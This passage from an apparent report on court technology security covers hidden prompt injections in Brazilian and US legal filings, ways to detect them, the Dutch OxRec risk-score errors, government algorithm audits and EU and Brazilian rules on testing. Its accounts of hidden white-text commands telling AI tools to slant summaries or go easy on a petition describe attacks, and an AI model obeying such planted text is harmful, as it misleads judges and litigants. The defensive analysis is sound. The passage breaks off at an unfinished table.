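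Some reports give the penalties in reais and others give a formula, which is partly why they seem to disagree. For Ibirité, Tavares reports a fine of R$8,100 and Ferraz reports one of five minimum wages. The fine in Zanin's case was two minimum wages, or R$3,242, so one minimum wage is R$1,621 and five are R$8,105. For Parauapebas, Sagin gives the value of the claim as R$842,500.87, and a tenth of that is the fine of roughly R$84,000 in the news reports. The dollar figures below use Lee and Wood's conversion of the Parauapebas fine.

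| Case | How the fine was set | Reais | US dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | 10% of the claim | 84,250 | 16,000 |
| Ibirité | Five minimum wages | 8,105 | 1,500 |
| Supreme Federal Court, September (votes of two justices) | Two minimum wages | 3,242 | 600 |
| Supreme Federal Court, October | Fixed sum | 5,000 | 950 |

The largest fine is about 26 times the smallest, and the difference has little obvious connection with how harmful each attempt was. A fine set as a percentage of the claim rises with what the lawyer stood to gain, whereas a fine of R$3,242 might not deter anyone in a valuable case. Lawyers may worry more about referral to the bar than about any of these fines. Brazil's courts have also begun to respond collectively. For example, Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) adopts a note from Minas Gerais that treats hidden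 prompts as bad-faith litigation.

### Whose software was the target

News reports usually describe these incidents as attacks on a court's AI. Some clearly were, because the lawyers in São Paulo and Belo Horizonte wanted something only a court can do, which was to grant urgent relief or summon a defendant. The hidden arguments at the Supreme Federal Court also make sense only if someone deciding the appeal uses AI to read them.

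The Parauapebas command does not fit that description well. The plaintiff's lawyers wanted the AI to contest their petition only superficially and not challenge their documents. In a Brazilian lawsuit, the defendant's lawyer does these things, not the judge, so the more likely target was a defence lawyer who planned to have a chatbot draft the reply. The court nonetheless treated the text as an attempt to manipulate Galileu. The two lawyers publicly disputed the fine and, Tavares reports, said they had meant to "protect the client from AI itself", which does not make clear whose AI they meant.

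If the command was aimed at the defence, Galileu's success is less reassuring. Galileu protected the court, against which the command would have been of little use, but it could not protect the defendant's lawyer, who might have put the same petition into an ordinary chatbot. In *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino trace the vulnerability to the use of generative AI both by lawyers for drafting and by courts to support decisions.

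Elliott's target is also uncertain. Only the court could reverse the clerk's refusal, but a summary that supported Elliott's motion might also have misled the defendant's lawyers. Spader presumed that the target could be the court, its staff or opposing counsel, and warned lawyers that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could contain similar text. The Ibirité lawyer asked for slanted summaries, which could have affected anyone who requested a summary.

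### Readers, software and old files

The three successful methods of detection have different weaknesses. Spader found Elliott's text because it left gaps on the page. A line of white type in a normal margin would leave no gap, and most judges do not inspect margins. Opposing lawyers may be better placed to find hidden text, because they read closely and gain something from exposing a trick. In Ibirité, opposing lawyers found text that ran through the footers of a 20-page appeal. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) advises lawyers to confirm that blank space contains no hidden text, but this would be a new habit for them, and a litigant without a lawyer is unlikely to have it.

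Software can check every filing as it arrives, before any model reads it. Lee and Wood recommend checking at that point because reviewing a summary afterwards does not reveal whose instructions the model followed. A program that searches for commands addressed to AI would catch the Parauapebas text easily, but might miss most of the 400 words at the Supreme Federal Court, which were largely legal argument. A program that looks for any difference between the text layer and the page image should catch both, but it would raise more false alarms and miss an instruction in ordinary type on page 60 of an exhibit. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts in documents, reports that people increasingly hide instructions to language models, for instance in white text, so developers of such programs will probably have more real examples to test them on.

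A retrospective search of filings the court already holds can find attacks made before anyone was checking for them, such as the one in the 2025 São Paulo petition. The court can repeat the search whenever detection improves. If a judge has already relied on a slanted summary, the search helps that case only if the court is willing to reopen the decision.

### What the counts leave out

On 20 May, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, opened an internal investigation into hidden commands. By early June it had identified at least 11 cases in four states, according to Ferraz. Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, gives a total of at least 40 filings on 11 November.

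Attacks may not have risen almost fourfold, because the June figure counts cases while the November figure counts filings, and one case can contain several filings with the same hidden text. The court may also have searched more files, or searched them better, as the year went on.

Neither figure comes with the number of filings searched, so the rate is unknown. Forty would be one in a hundred if 4,000 filings were searched, which would be a serious problem for any court, but only one in ten thousand if 400,000 were.

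The counts also leave out attacks that the court missed. Two independent searches of the same files would give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one search finds 30 filings with hidden text and the other finds 40, with 20 in common. The second search found two-thirds of what the first one did. If it also found two-thirds of all filings with hidden text, there are 60 in total, including ten that neither search found. The estimate would be too low if both searches relied on the same clue, such as white type, because they would tend to miss the same attacks. The detected attacks are probably also the clumsier ones, such as the Parauapebas command, which began with a misspelled word.

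The most important unknown is whether any attack succeeded. In Connecticut there was no AI system to influence, Zanin says he does not use AI in his analysis, Galileu blocked the text in Parauapebas, and the lawyer in Ibirité withdrew the appeal. Luis Felipe Salomão, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, told Bonin's magazine that all the systems affecting the court's daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud. A barrier that catches 40 filings may still let others through, and the number caught does not measure how many it missed.

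The São Paulo petition is a better case in which to look for an effect, because its hidden text went unnoticed from 2025 until May 2026. The court would first have to check whether any tool summarised or sorted the petition in that time, which requires records of the tool's version and output. It could then run the same version on the petition with and without the hidden text, several times each, since a model's output varies from run to run. If the hidden text consistently changed the output, the attack worked on the tool. Any effect on the case would depend on how the judge and staff used that output.

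## Break-ins, reported flaws and official inspections

Hidden text enters a court through the ordinary filing system, where anyone can look for it, but intruders who break into a court's computers may leave fewer traces. Most known break-ins let someone read records or block access to them, and there is little public evidence about whether the intruders changed anything. Inspectors in the Netherlands and California have documented in much more detail other failures that happened without an attacker.

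### Sealed files in the US federal courts

Lawyers file documents in US federal courts through a system called CM/ECF, and the public can read most of them through PACER. On 7 August 2025 the judiciary confirmed that attackers had targeted this system. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025) describes the attacks as sophisticated and persistent, but does not identify the attackers or disclose what they accessed.

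Two Bloomberg Government articles gave more details from unnamed sources. *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025) reported that the attackers targeted weaknesses similar to ones that intruders had exploited in 2020, during the SolarWinds attack on US government agencies. A later article, *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases*, reported that the intruders were foreign and had reached sealed files, though it was unclear what kind of information they could read.

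Changes in court procedures support the claim that sealed files were at risk. At least 14 courts changed how they handle sensitive documents in 2025, ten of them between late July and mid-August. On 24 July, two weeks before the judiciary's public statement, a federal court in southern Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents on paper. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2025) withdrew its temporary filing rules in September, but it now puts a placeholder in the system instead of certain sensitive documents. Anyone who needs the real document has to ask the court for it.

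These measures make sealed documents harder to steal but do little to prevent alteration of the public documents on which developers train case-outcome models. The judiciary did not mention altered records or a search for them in its statement, and the news reports are about what the intruders could read. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone tampered with a predictive tool or its data. A court could test for tampering by comparing a sample of stored filings with the copies the opposing parties received at the time.

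The evidence on ransomware at state courts is thinner. Matić Bošković and Kostić list attacks on the Texas judiciary in 2020 and on the Los Angeles County Superior Court, where online services failed and cases were delayed. They date the Los Angeles attack to March 2022 but cite a statement the court issued in 2024, so the date is doubtful. Ransomware attacks are also poor evidence about covert tampering, because attackers who want a ransom have to make the attack known.

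### What outsiders can test

In a December 2025 test, security researchers used hidden text against vLex's legal assistant, Vincent. The test proved that an outsider could manipulate a product that lawyers were using, but it did not show whether anyone had done so in a real case. vLex's repair covers only the flaw that the researchers reported.

Researchers can test a product like Vincent if they can get an account, but not a risk score that runs inside a probation service's own software. The lack of published attacks on such scores is therefore very weak evidence that they are secure.

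OxRec, the Dutch risk score with the swapped formulas, was a partial exception. Its formula and weights were public, and every probation report that used it stated the percentage it produced. A defence lawyer who knew the answers on a client's form could have recalculated the score and seen that it did not match. The error still went unnoticed from 2018 until inspectors read the code in 2025.

Probation officers could not easily notice it. The software did not show them how much each answer contributed to the score, and it displayed the score just before asking for their own final judgment. They heard in a training podcast that their judgment alone was about as reliable as a coin toss. Their conclusions matched OxRec's in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway, but officers told the inspectors that the score sometimes decided doubtful cases.

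### Inside OxRec's code

Between January and October 2025, the Dutch justice inspectorate carried out its first investigation of algorithms, examining the three organisations that provide probation services (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, 2026). The organisations used seven algorithms, and the inspectors looked closely at the four that predict reoffending: OxRec and three scales for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

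The inspectors had white-box access. They read the source code, design documents and version history. They also interviewed managers, IT staff, privacy officers and five probation officers, and studied the training material. Their list of methods does not include a simulated attack, such as entering false answers to see how far a defendant could lower his score.

OxRec adds or subtracts a weight for each of 13 facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. The weights come from Cox regression, a statistical method in which a weight of b multiplies the estimated rate of reoffending by e^b. The published weight for drug misuse in the general reoffending formula is 0.571, but the inspectors found 0.512 in the software. The software therefore multiplied the estimated rate by about 1.67 for drug misuse, instead of 1.77.

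The other two programming errors interacted. OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the programmers had swapped them. They had also classified anyone imprisoned for less than six months as a non-prisoner.

| Person | Correct formula | Software's classification | Formula applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprisoned for six months or more | Prisoner | Prisoner | Non-prisoner |
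| Imprisoned for less than six months | Prisoner | Non-prisoner | Prisoner |
| Not imprisoned | Non-prisoner | Non-prisoner | Prisoner |

For short-term prisoners, the two errors cancelled out. If a programmer had noticed only the swap and reversed it, the software would have started using the wrong formula for these prisoners. This is a good reason to run a full set of test cases after every repair. The inspectors found that the probation service had too few software tests to catch the original errors, and they recommended checking the software again after any change.

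The version history also showed that the errors had been in the software since its introduction in 2018, which points to a programming mistake and makes later tampering unlikely. If the formulas had instead been swapped in 2022, the inspectors would have had to check who was logged in at the time.

### What the 21% counts

To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. For each one, they calculated the score the developers intended and the score the probation service's version produced, then compared the risk bands. For general reoffending, a score below 30% is low risk, 30% to 50% is medium and anything higher is high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

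| Band compared with the intended one | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The general score was too low for 75% of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. When it was too high, it was off by 6.2 points on average. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. Scores for violent reoffending were less affected because the two swapped formulas differ less for that outcome.

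These are percentages of possible combinations of answers, but the public accounts presented them as percentages of people. In its press release, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid wrote of misjudged risk in about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system gets it wrong 20% of the time. The simulation counted each combination once, however common or rare it was. Applying its error rate to the more than 43,500 times a year the probation service used OxRec would put about 9,200 people a year in the wrong band, but the true number could be higher or lower, depending on how often defendants have the combinations that come out wrong. The inspectors did not check which real cases had changed band, or whether the errors had affected the advice or the sentence.

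The finding that most of the wrong scores were too low may not hold for real defendants either. The swap lowered the scores of longer-term prisoners and raised those of people who had not been in prison. Three of the form's four categories for length of detention cover six months or more, so longer-term prisoners probably make up a much larger share of the simulated combinations than of the people the service advises on, who include suspects awaiting trial. Scores that were too high may therefore have been more common in practice than in the simulation. The service could check this by recalculating the scores in its own files.

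The 21% also includes the effect of two factors that the Dutch version leaves out: migration background and serious mental illness, such as psychosis. The probation service dropped migration background because using it would have been discriminatory. The software instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records the developers used. The Dutch data had no information on serious mental illness, so the software assumes that nobody has one, and the scores of people who do are too low. The inspectors give only one combined figure for all these problems, so it doesn't show how many bands would change if the programmers corrected only their own mistakes.

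Even correct software would have had weaknesses. The developers fitted the formula to 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. When they checked it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they scaled down everyone's predictions but kept the Swedish weights. The Dutch version also defines 11 of the 13 facts differently. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch form also counts volunteering and looking after children.

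The Dutch check produced an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The inspectors call 0.68 limited. This figure describes the formula, and the software errors were an additional problem.

The inspectors found no programming errors in the three scales for sexual offences, but the scales' data are even older. STATIC-99R, the best known, is based mostly on North American records from 1957 to 2007. Its "high" band starts at an estimated risk of 19.6%, so a man with a 25% risk would be rated "high", while OxRec rates a 25% risk of general reoffending as "low". Officers see only the STATIC-99R band and the points for each question, not the percentage. The two tools predict different offences, but a judge who reads both words in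 one report could easily misunderstand them.

### Nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends money and carries out policy, had looked at a wider range of systems four years earlier. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers algorithms at nine public bodies, including a police system that forecasts where and when crime is likely and a program that sends traffic fines to the right address. The others do things like award housing benefit and check passport photographs. Most are not predictive legal tools, but they depend on the same kinds of access controls.

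Six of the nine algorithms did not meet the basic requirements. The auditors had chosen algorithms that affect many people and seemed likely to have problems, so this failure rate is not an estimate for the government as a whole. The three that passed were technically simple. Two only exchange data between organisations, and the third is a decision tree that helps to judge whether people are medically fit to drive.

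The auditors used their own framework, published in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). Its questions cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer management and ethics. Those on computer management are the most useful for a security audit. They include whether the organisation keeps logs, whether it withdraws access when an employee leaves, and whether ordinary users can reach the database directly. Someone who can edit the database may be able to alter a result without changing the algorithm.

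The Algemene Rekenkamer's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, describes how the auditors reached their judgments. Each organisation had to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and supply documents as proof. At least two auditors assessed the answers, sent the organisation their assessment for comment and then revised it. The auditors also interviewed staff and looked at the models. They did not report trying to break into a system or feeding it false data.

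Six organisations could not show that only staff who needed to could access or change the algorithm and its data. The English summary makes the stronger claim that they did not know which staff had access. In the full report, part of the problem is missing evidence, because some organisations that had outsourced their systems supplied no information about the controls. An agency with good security could fail this kind of audit because its records are poor. A well-documented agency could also pass despite having a forgotten administrator account, which an attack test would be more likely to find.

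Outsourcing caused the clearest loss of control. The agency responsible for identity documents used a supplier's algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs, but its contract had no clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency didn't know which features of a photograph the algorithm used and couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. A court that buys a risk score on similar terms would have trouble investigating a suspected attack, because it would need the supplier's help to find out how the system normally behaves.

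Not all the organisations accepted the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). In answers to questions from members of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the government later objected that the auditors had judged the police system under the general privacy law, although a separate law covers police data. This objection may be fair for the privacy score, but the auditors took the criteria for the access findings from an international security standard and the government's own security rules.

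The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms during repairs. They replied that the existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being. They may have been right, but they worked for the organisations whose controls had just failed the audit.

### California's gang database

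A predictive tool can also fail because the records it receives are wrong. Police agencies throughout California share CalGang, a database of suspected gang members and the reasons for suspecting them. CalGang makes no predictions, but its mistakes could affect any risk score that used gang membership as a fact about a defendant.

The California State Auditor concluded in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) that weak oversight had let questionable information into the database. Police agencies enter the information themselves. The state justice department pays to maintain the software, but two other bodies govern the system. Ho reports in *Auditor calls for DOJ oversight of Calif. gang database* that the database listed roughly 150,000 people, many without proper justification.

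The San Diego Union-Tribune (2016) reported that a few of the agencies surveyed had used CalGang outside police investigations, to screen people for jobs or military service. The auditors recommended that the agencies they had singled out bring in an outside party to check all their entries and delete those that did not belong. Most of the agencies agreed, but the Sonoma County sheriff's office disputed the findings and said that following the recommendations would force it to give up its regional role in running the system.

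This remedy would work against some attacks as well as carelessness. If an officer adds a rival's name out of spite, the file behind the entry will probably contain no good evidence, and a reviewer who compares the two will notice whether or not anyone suspects malice. The check would fail if the officer had also invented the evidence, and it must be repeated as new entries arrive. California partly guards against agencies forgetting recommendations. According to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendations* (2016), agencies that have not carried out a recommendation after one year must tell the auditor and the legislature why not or when they will.

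### Attackers and mistakes

The table compares the causes of these failures.

| Failure | Cause | Evidence of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| US federal filing system, 2025 | Weaknesses similar to those exploited in 2020 | Yes |
| Vincent, 2025 | Assistant followed text hidden in a document | Only the researchers who tested it |
| OxRec's calculation errors | Swapped formulas, a wrong weight, missing facts | None |
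| OxRec's limited accuracy in the Netherlands | Old Swedish data, changed definitions | None |
| Access control at six Dutch organisations | Missing controls or missing proof of them | None reported |
| CalGang's unsupported entries | Poor record-keeping and oversight | None reported |

The table depends on what people looked for, so it doesn't show that agencies can leave attacks for later. The inspectors read code and records, which is a good way to find mistakes, but nobody tried to attack OxRec or the nine government algorithms. A probation service with no software tests should probably still address mistakes first, and some of that work also protects against attacks. Test cases with known answers would catch swapped formulas whether a programmer swapped them by accident or for a bribe.

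The lack of reported attacks on risk scores is weak evidence that they are safe. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the news, that somebody has manipulated a particular tool. Let d be the probability that someone would notice the manipulation and make it public. If no report appears, the probability of manipulation becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attack has occurred. If an attack has a 90% chance of coming to light, the absence of reports reduces the probability to about 1%, which is reassuring. If that chance is only 5%, the absence of reports reduces the probability to about 9.5%, so it is almost no evidence of safety. The 10% is invented, and the true figure could be far lower. The calculation shows only that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely an attack is to come to light.

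Manipulation of risk scores seems unlikely to be noticed. OxRec's errors affected scores throughout the country for seven years without anyone noticing, although the correct formula was public. An attacker who changed the records of three defendants would leave much less to find. The Dutch auditors also saw organisations treat the absence of error messages as proof that an algorithm was working properly, but a successful manipulation need not produce an error message, because the program may run normally on false data.

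Even when someone discovers an attack, the public may hear about it late or learn only part of it. The Florida court had changed its filing rules two weeks before the federal judiciary announced the attacks, and the announcement left out what the intruders had reached. Officials may have good reasons for delaying or withholding details, such as an unfinished investigation or an unfixed weakness, but an outsider counting reported attacks will get too low a number.

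The absence of reported attacks is more informative when an organisation keeps records of access and changes. The inspectors could trace OxRec's errors to 2018 because the probation service had kept a version history. An organisation that cannot show who was able to change its algorithm would find it much harder to tell whether a wrong formula was a mistake or an attack.

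## Laws, standards and court programmes that call for security testing

The European Union and Brazil have both adopted rules that require records like OxRec's version history for some legal tools and also address deliberate misuse. But neither yet has a binding rule that specifies which attacks a court should try on a tool or how many the tool must withstand.

### Which legal tools the EU treats as high-risk

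The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its main security duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Legal tools qualify through Annex III. Its law enforcement entry includes systems that assess whether someone is likely to offend or reoffend, and its justice entry, point 8(a), covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts.

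Probation services seem to fall under law enforcement. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a "law enforcement authority" includes public bodies that carry out criminal penalties and any other body given that power by national law. A risk score such as OxRec would therefore be high-risk, provided it counts as AI.

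The entry on justice is harder to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain it through examples. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) add that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act exempts some systems on the list, including those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare material for a human assessment or improve work that a human has already finished. The table gives some of the Commission's examples for courts.

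| What the tool does for a court | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | Yes | Interprets facts and applies law |
| Chooses precedents by analysing the facts | Yes | Helps with the core judicial task |
| Searches case law by keyword | No | Works as a search engine |
| Transcribes hearings | No | Only records |
| Summarises transcripts or selects key arguments | Possibly | May influence the decision |
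| Builds a timeline from the evidence | No | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Sorts new claims by type | No | Narrow or preparatory task |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | Yes | Makes a substantive assessment |

A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by describing each module of a larger system separately, because the Commission would assess the modules together. But the same software can be high-risk when a judge uses it and unregulated when a lawyer does. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, notes that the draft excludes tools for lawyers, since lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The exclusion covers technology-assisted review by law firms and any case-outcome model that a litigator buys to decide whether to settle.

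The Commission sorts tools by their influence on the decision, which is a poor guide to how easily someone can attack them. A timeline tool reads documents that the parties supply, and one of those documents could contain a hidden instruction to leave out a meeting. That omission could do as much harm as a slanted draft judgment, and a judge might be less suspicious of a list of dates than of an argument. Under the draft guidelines, the Act's security duties for high-risk systems would not apply to the maker of such a tool.

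### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. One paragraph deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and would cover OxRec's swapped formulas. Another deals with attacks. In the wording that DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reproduces from the official text, systems must withstand efforts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, results or performance. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

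- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the legal difficulties in these provisions. It distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those that arise naturally, for instance because new cases differ from the training data. Both kinds can originate in the model, its inputs or its training data. OxRec had a natural problem when its developers applied Swedish weights to Dutch defendants, and it would have an adversarial problem if a defendant lied about his drinking. An auditor who tested for only one kind would cover only part of Article 15.

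The phrase "unauthorised third parties" poorly describes the people who might attack machine-learning systems used in law. A litigant has permission to file documents, a clerk has permission to edit records, and a lawyer who labels documents for training is doing an assigned job. A court could reasonably hold that permission to file documents does not include permission to manipulate the software. That interpretation would probably cover the litigant, but a vendor that conceals a weakness in its own product is not a third party under any interpretation.

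Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, although a hidden command can reasonably be counted among inputs designed to make a model err. The larger gap is that the article sets no minimum score, so it does not settle whether the retrained H-BERT's accuracy under attack would be "appropriate" for a court.

### Who checks compliance, and when

The Act calls the check a conformity assessment. An independent organisation called a notified body carries it out for some products, but under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the providers of justice tools and risk scores do it themselves. A public authority that develops a tool for its own use is also a provider. The Dutch probation service, which missed errors in its own version of OxRec for years, would therefore have had to assess that tool itself.

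National regulators can investigate later. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Sending someone to prison because of a manipulated score might qualify. Providers would not have to report an attack that the software blocked, so a regulator could receive no reports about a court even if its software blocked hidden commands every week.

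None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation 2026/1744, the first substantive amendment to the Act, postponed the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date.

### The draft European standard

At the European Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC, two organisations that write European standards, are preparing a standard that is supposed to set out detailed tests. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it can presume that its system meets the parts of Article 15 that the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't follow it must show compliance another way.

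The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from May 2026 and carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. The public enquiry ends on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards institute's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A formal vote would normally follow, but to save time CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip it temporarily for AI standards whose enquiry ends positively, and to deal with any comments in the next version. A weakness that a commenter points out during the enquiry could therefore remain in the first edition.

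The draft comes closer than the Act to requiring real attacks. Its chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team testing, in which a team plays the attacker. Other headings cover which events in a system's life should trigger a test, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and the criteria for passing. The draft defines indirect prompt injection, and its definition of poisoning includes tampering with documents that a system retrieves while answering. Tampering with a law firm's archive that a system searches for answers would therefore count as poisoning, even if nobody trained a model on the archive.

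Some attacks on legal tools would still fall outside the tests. The draft defines an adversarial example as a small change to a typical input, which covers a swapped synonym but probably not a lawyer's retelling of the whole story. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it would not cover a break-in like the one at the Dutch prosecution service. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can choose an alternative and justify the choice in its technical documentation. That is sensible for a young field, but the provider of a risk score would carry out the assessment itself as well as write the justification for it.

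The draft's price is a smaller obstacle for outsiders. DIN charges at least €149.80, which a defence lawyer may have to pay to find out what tests a client's risk score should pass.

### Brazil's binding rules

Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça) oversees the administration of the country's courts, except the Supreme Federal Court. Its main rules on AI are in *Resolução nº 615*, published in March 2025, which binds the courts the council oversees. Those courts had 12 months from publication to bring existing projects into line.

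The resolution classifies tools as prohibited, high-risk or low-risk. Judges may not base decisions on software that evaluates someone's personality, characteristics or behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime or reoffend. A Brazilian judge probably could not lawfully rely on a score like OxRec in a judgment, whereas the EU permits and regulates such scores. High-risk tools include those that weigh evidence, classify facts as crimes or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. Low-risk tools summarise documents, sort cases, transcribe hearings or draft text for a judge who supervises the work and settles the final version.

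Drafting a judgment is thus high-risk in the Commission's examples and usually low-risk in Brazil. The Brazilian boundary between the two classes is also easy to cross, because a program that drafts the reasons for a judgment will often reach a conclusion about how the law applies. Brazil's classification is awkward for security because the hidden commands in Brazilian filings were aimed largely at summaries and drafts, so the tools that people are known to attack mostly belong to the class with lighter supervision.

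High-risk tools need regular audits and continuous monitoring, while courts must review low-risk ones periodically. Before a high-risk tool goes into use, it must have automatic logs wherever technically possible, partly so that staff can check its robustness and identify malicious use. Some duties extend beyond high-risk tools. When generative AI helps to draft a judicial act, the court's internal system must record this automatically, although the judge need not mention it in the decision. Electronic case systems must also list the models in use and their versions. With these records, a court could find out whether any tool had read a petition doctored with hidden text before someone noticed the text.

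The resolution also protects training data. Systems must use version control and access records to prevent anyone from altering data between its receipt and its use in development. Courts must keep a copy of the dataset used for each significant version of a model. A court can delete files that are too large to store indefinitely, but no sooner than a year after they go out of use. An auditor could compare the copies to find records that someone changed between versions. This would not reveal a record that was already false when the court received it, such as a conviction under the wrong person's name.

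A national committee on AI in the judiciary sets the audit method and the deadlines for corrections. It can also arrange inspections, but its monitoring is not disciplinary. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça does not require auditors to have unrestricted access to source code, as long as other mechanisms provide transparency. This may make it easier to buy commercial products, but auditors without the code may miss errors like OxRec's swapped formulas, which the Dutch inspectors found by reading the code.

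Courts must report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them, with a description, the causes and the corrective measures. Three days is a short time to find the cause of a manipulated output. As in the EU, the duty depends on harm. An event counts only if it had a negative effect on the system, its data or the service, so courts might not have to report a command that a filter stopped.

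The resolution calls for audits of security and robustness but does not specify simulated attacks. The committee can add these to its protocol. The only amendment so far, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 674* (2026), raised the number of council members on the committee from two to three and reserved one seat for the councillor responsible for data protection. It did not change the rules on risk classes, logs or audits.

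### The technical note of June 2026

Attack tests entered Brazilian policy after the Parauapebas case. On 27 May 2026, about two weeks after that ruling, the committee issued a technical opinion on prompt injection, which the council approved unanimously on 9 June. In the decision (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, *Nota Técnica*, 2026), the rapporteur Rodrigo Badaró cited Parauapebas and the filings that the Superior Court of Justice had found. He justified acting nationally on the grounds that courts share software through a common digital platform, so a weakness in one court's tool can affect others.

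The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) starts by distinguishing attacks meant to make a system leak something, such as a password, a sealed document or its internal instructions, from attacks meant to change how the system behaves. A fixed filter on the output can often stop leaks, because staff can list in advance what must never appear. A filter is much weaker against changes in behaviour, since a summary can look impartial and still reflect a hidden instruction.

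The council therefore wants protection to begin when a document enters the system, preferably in separate software that prepares documents before any model reads them. This software would record each passage's font size, colour, contrast, position and layer. It would pass the normally visible text to the model and set aside anything suspicious, such as white type, comments or text beyond the edge of the page. Staff should keep the suspicious material and the reason for removing it, because OCR would discard this evidence.

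Further controls apply to the answer. A summarising tool would fill in fixed fields, such as the facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably citing the page that supports each one. If it produced a phrase like "julgo procedente" ("I rule in favour"), the system could block the answer or send it to a person, because a summarising tool should not decide cases.

The proposed audit would test both the model and the software that prepares documents. Testers would submit petitions, PDFs, images and collections of documents containing:

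- hidden, tiny or low-contrast text
- commands in metadata and comments
- overlapping objects, invisible layers and text outside the visible page
- active links
- images that mislead OCR
- malicious material in the collections that a tool searches

They would then check whether the system had separated the suspicious text, recorded where each passage came from and treated the documents as untrusted data.

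The council warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security, and arithmetic supports this. If a tool obeys a hidden command once in 50 attempts, and the attempts are independent, a test with 20 doctored petitions would miss the weakness about two times in three. A test with 200 would miss it less than 2% of the time. The note calls for varied, adaptive and periodic tests, but it doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how often to test or what failure rate is acceptable.

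The list also omits some attacks that researchers have shown to work, including synonym swaps like those that defeated BERT and the poisoning of training records, though it does cover poisoned search collections. An instruction in ordinary black type would pass through the preparation software as visible text. The audit might still catch it by checking whether the model obeys instructions in the case file, but only if the testers thought to include a visible one.

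### Incidents, responsibilities and what is binding

Under the note's proposal, staff who suspect manipulation would preserve the source document and a hash (a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes) of the relevant passages. They would also save the versions of the model and its standing instructions, its settings, the input and output logs, the user's name, and any filters or alerts that the event triggered. They would then contain the problem, inform the responsible people and, if necessary, refer it to technical or security teams. With these records, an investigator could run the same document again under the same conditions. A 2021 resolution already provides procedures and response teams for cyber incidents.

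The note also suggests that courts certify any detected command in the case file, so that the parties and the judge know about it. The certificate could identify the document, the type of hidden content, what the system did with it, the time and the model's version. The judge still decides on any sanctions.

The table separates the duties from the recommendations.

| Subject | Binding under Resolution 615 | Recommended in the technical note |
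|---|---|---|
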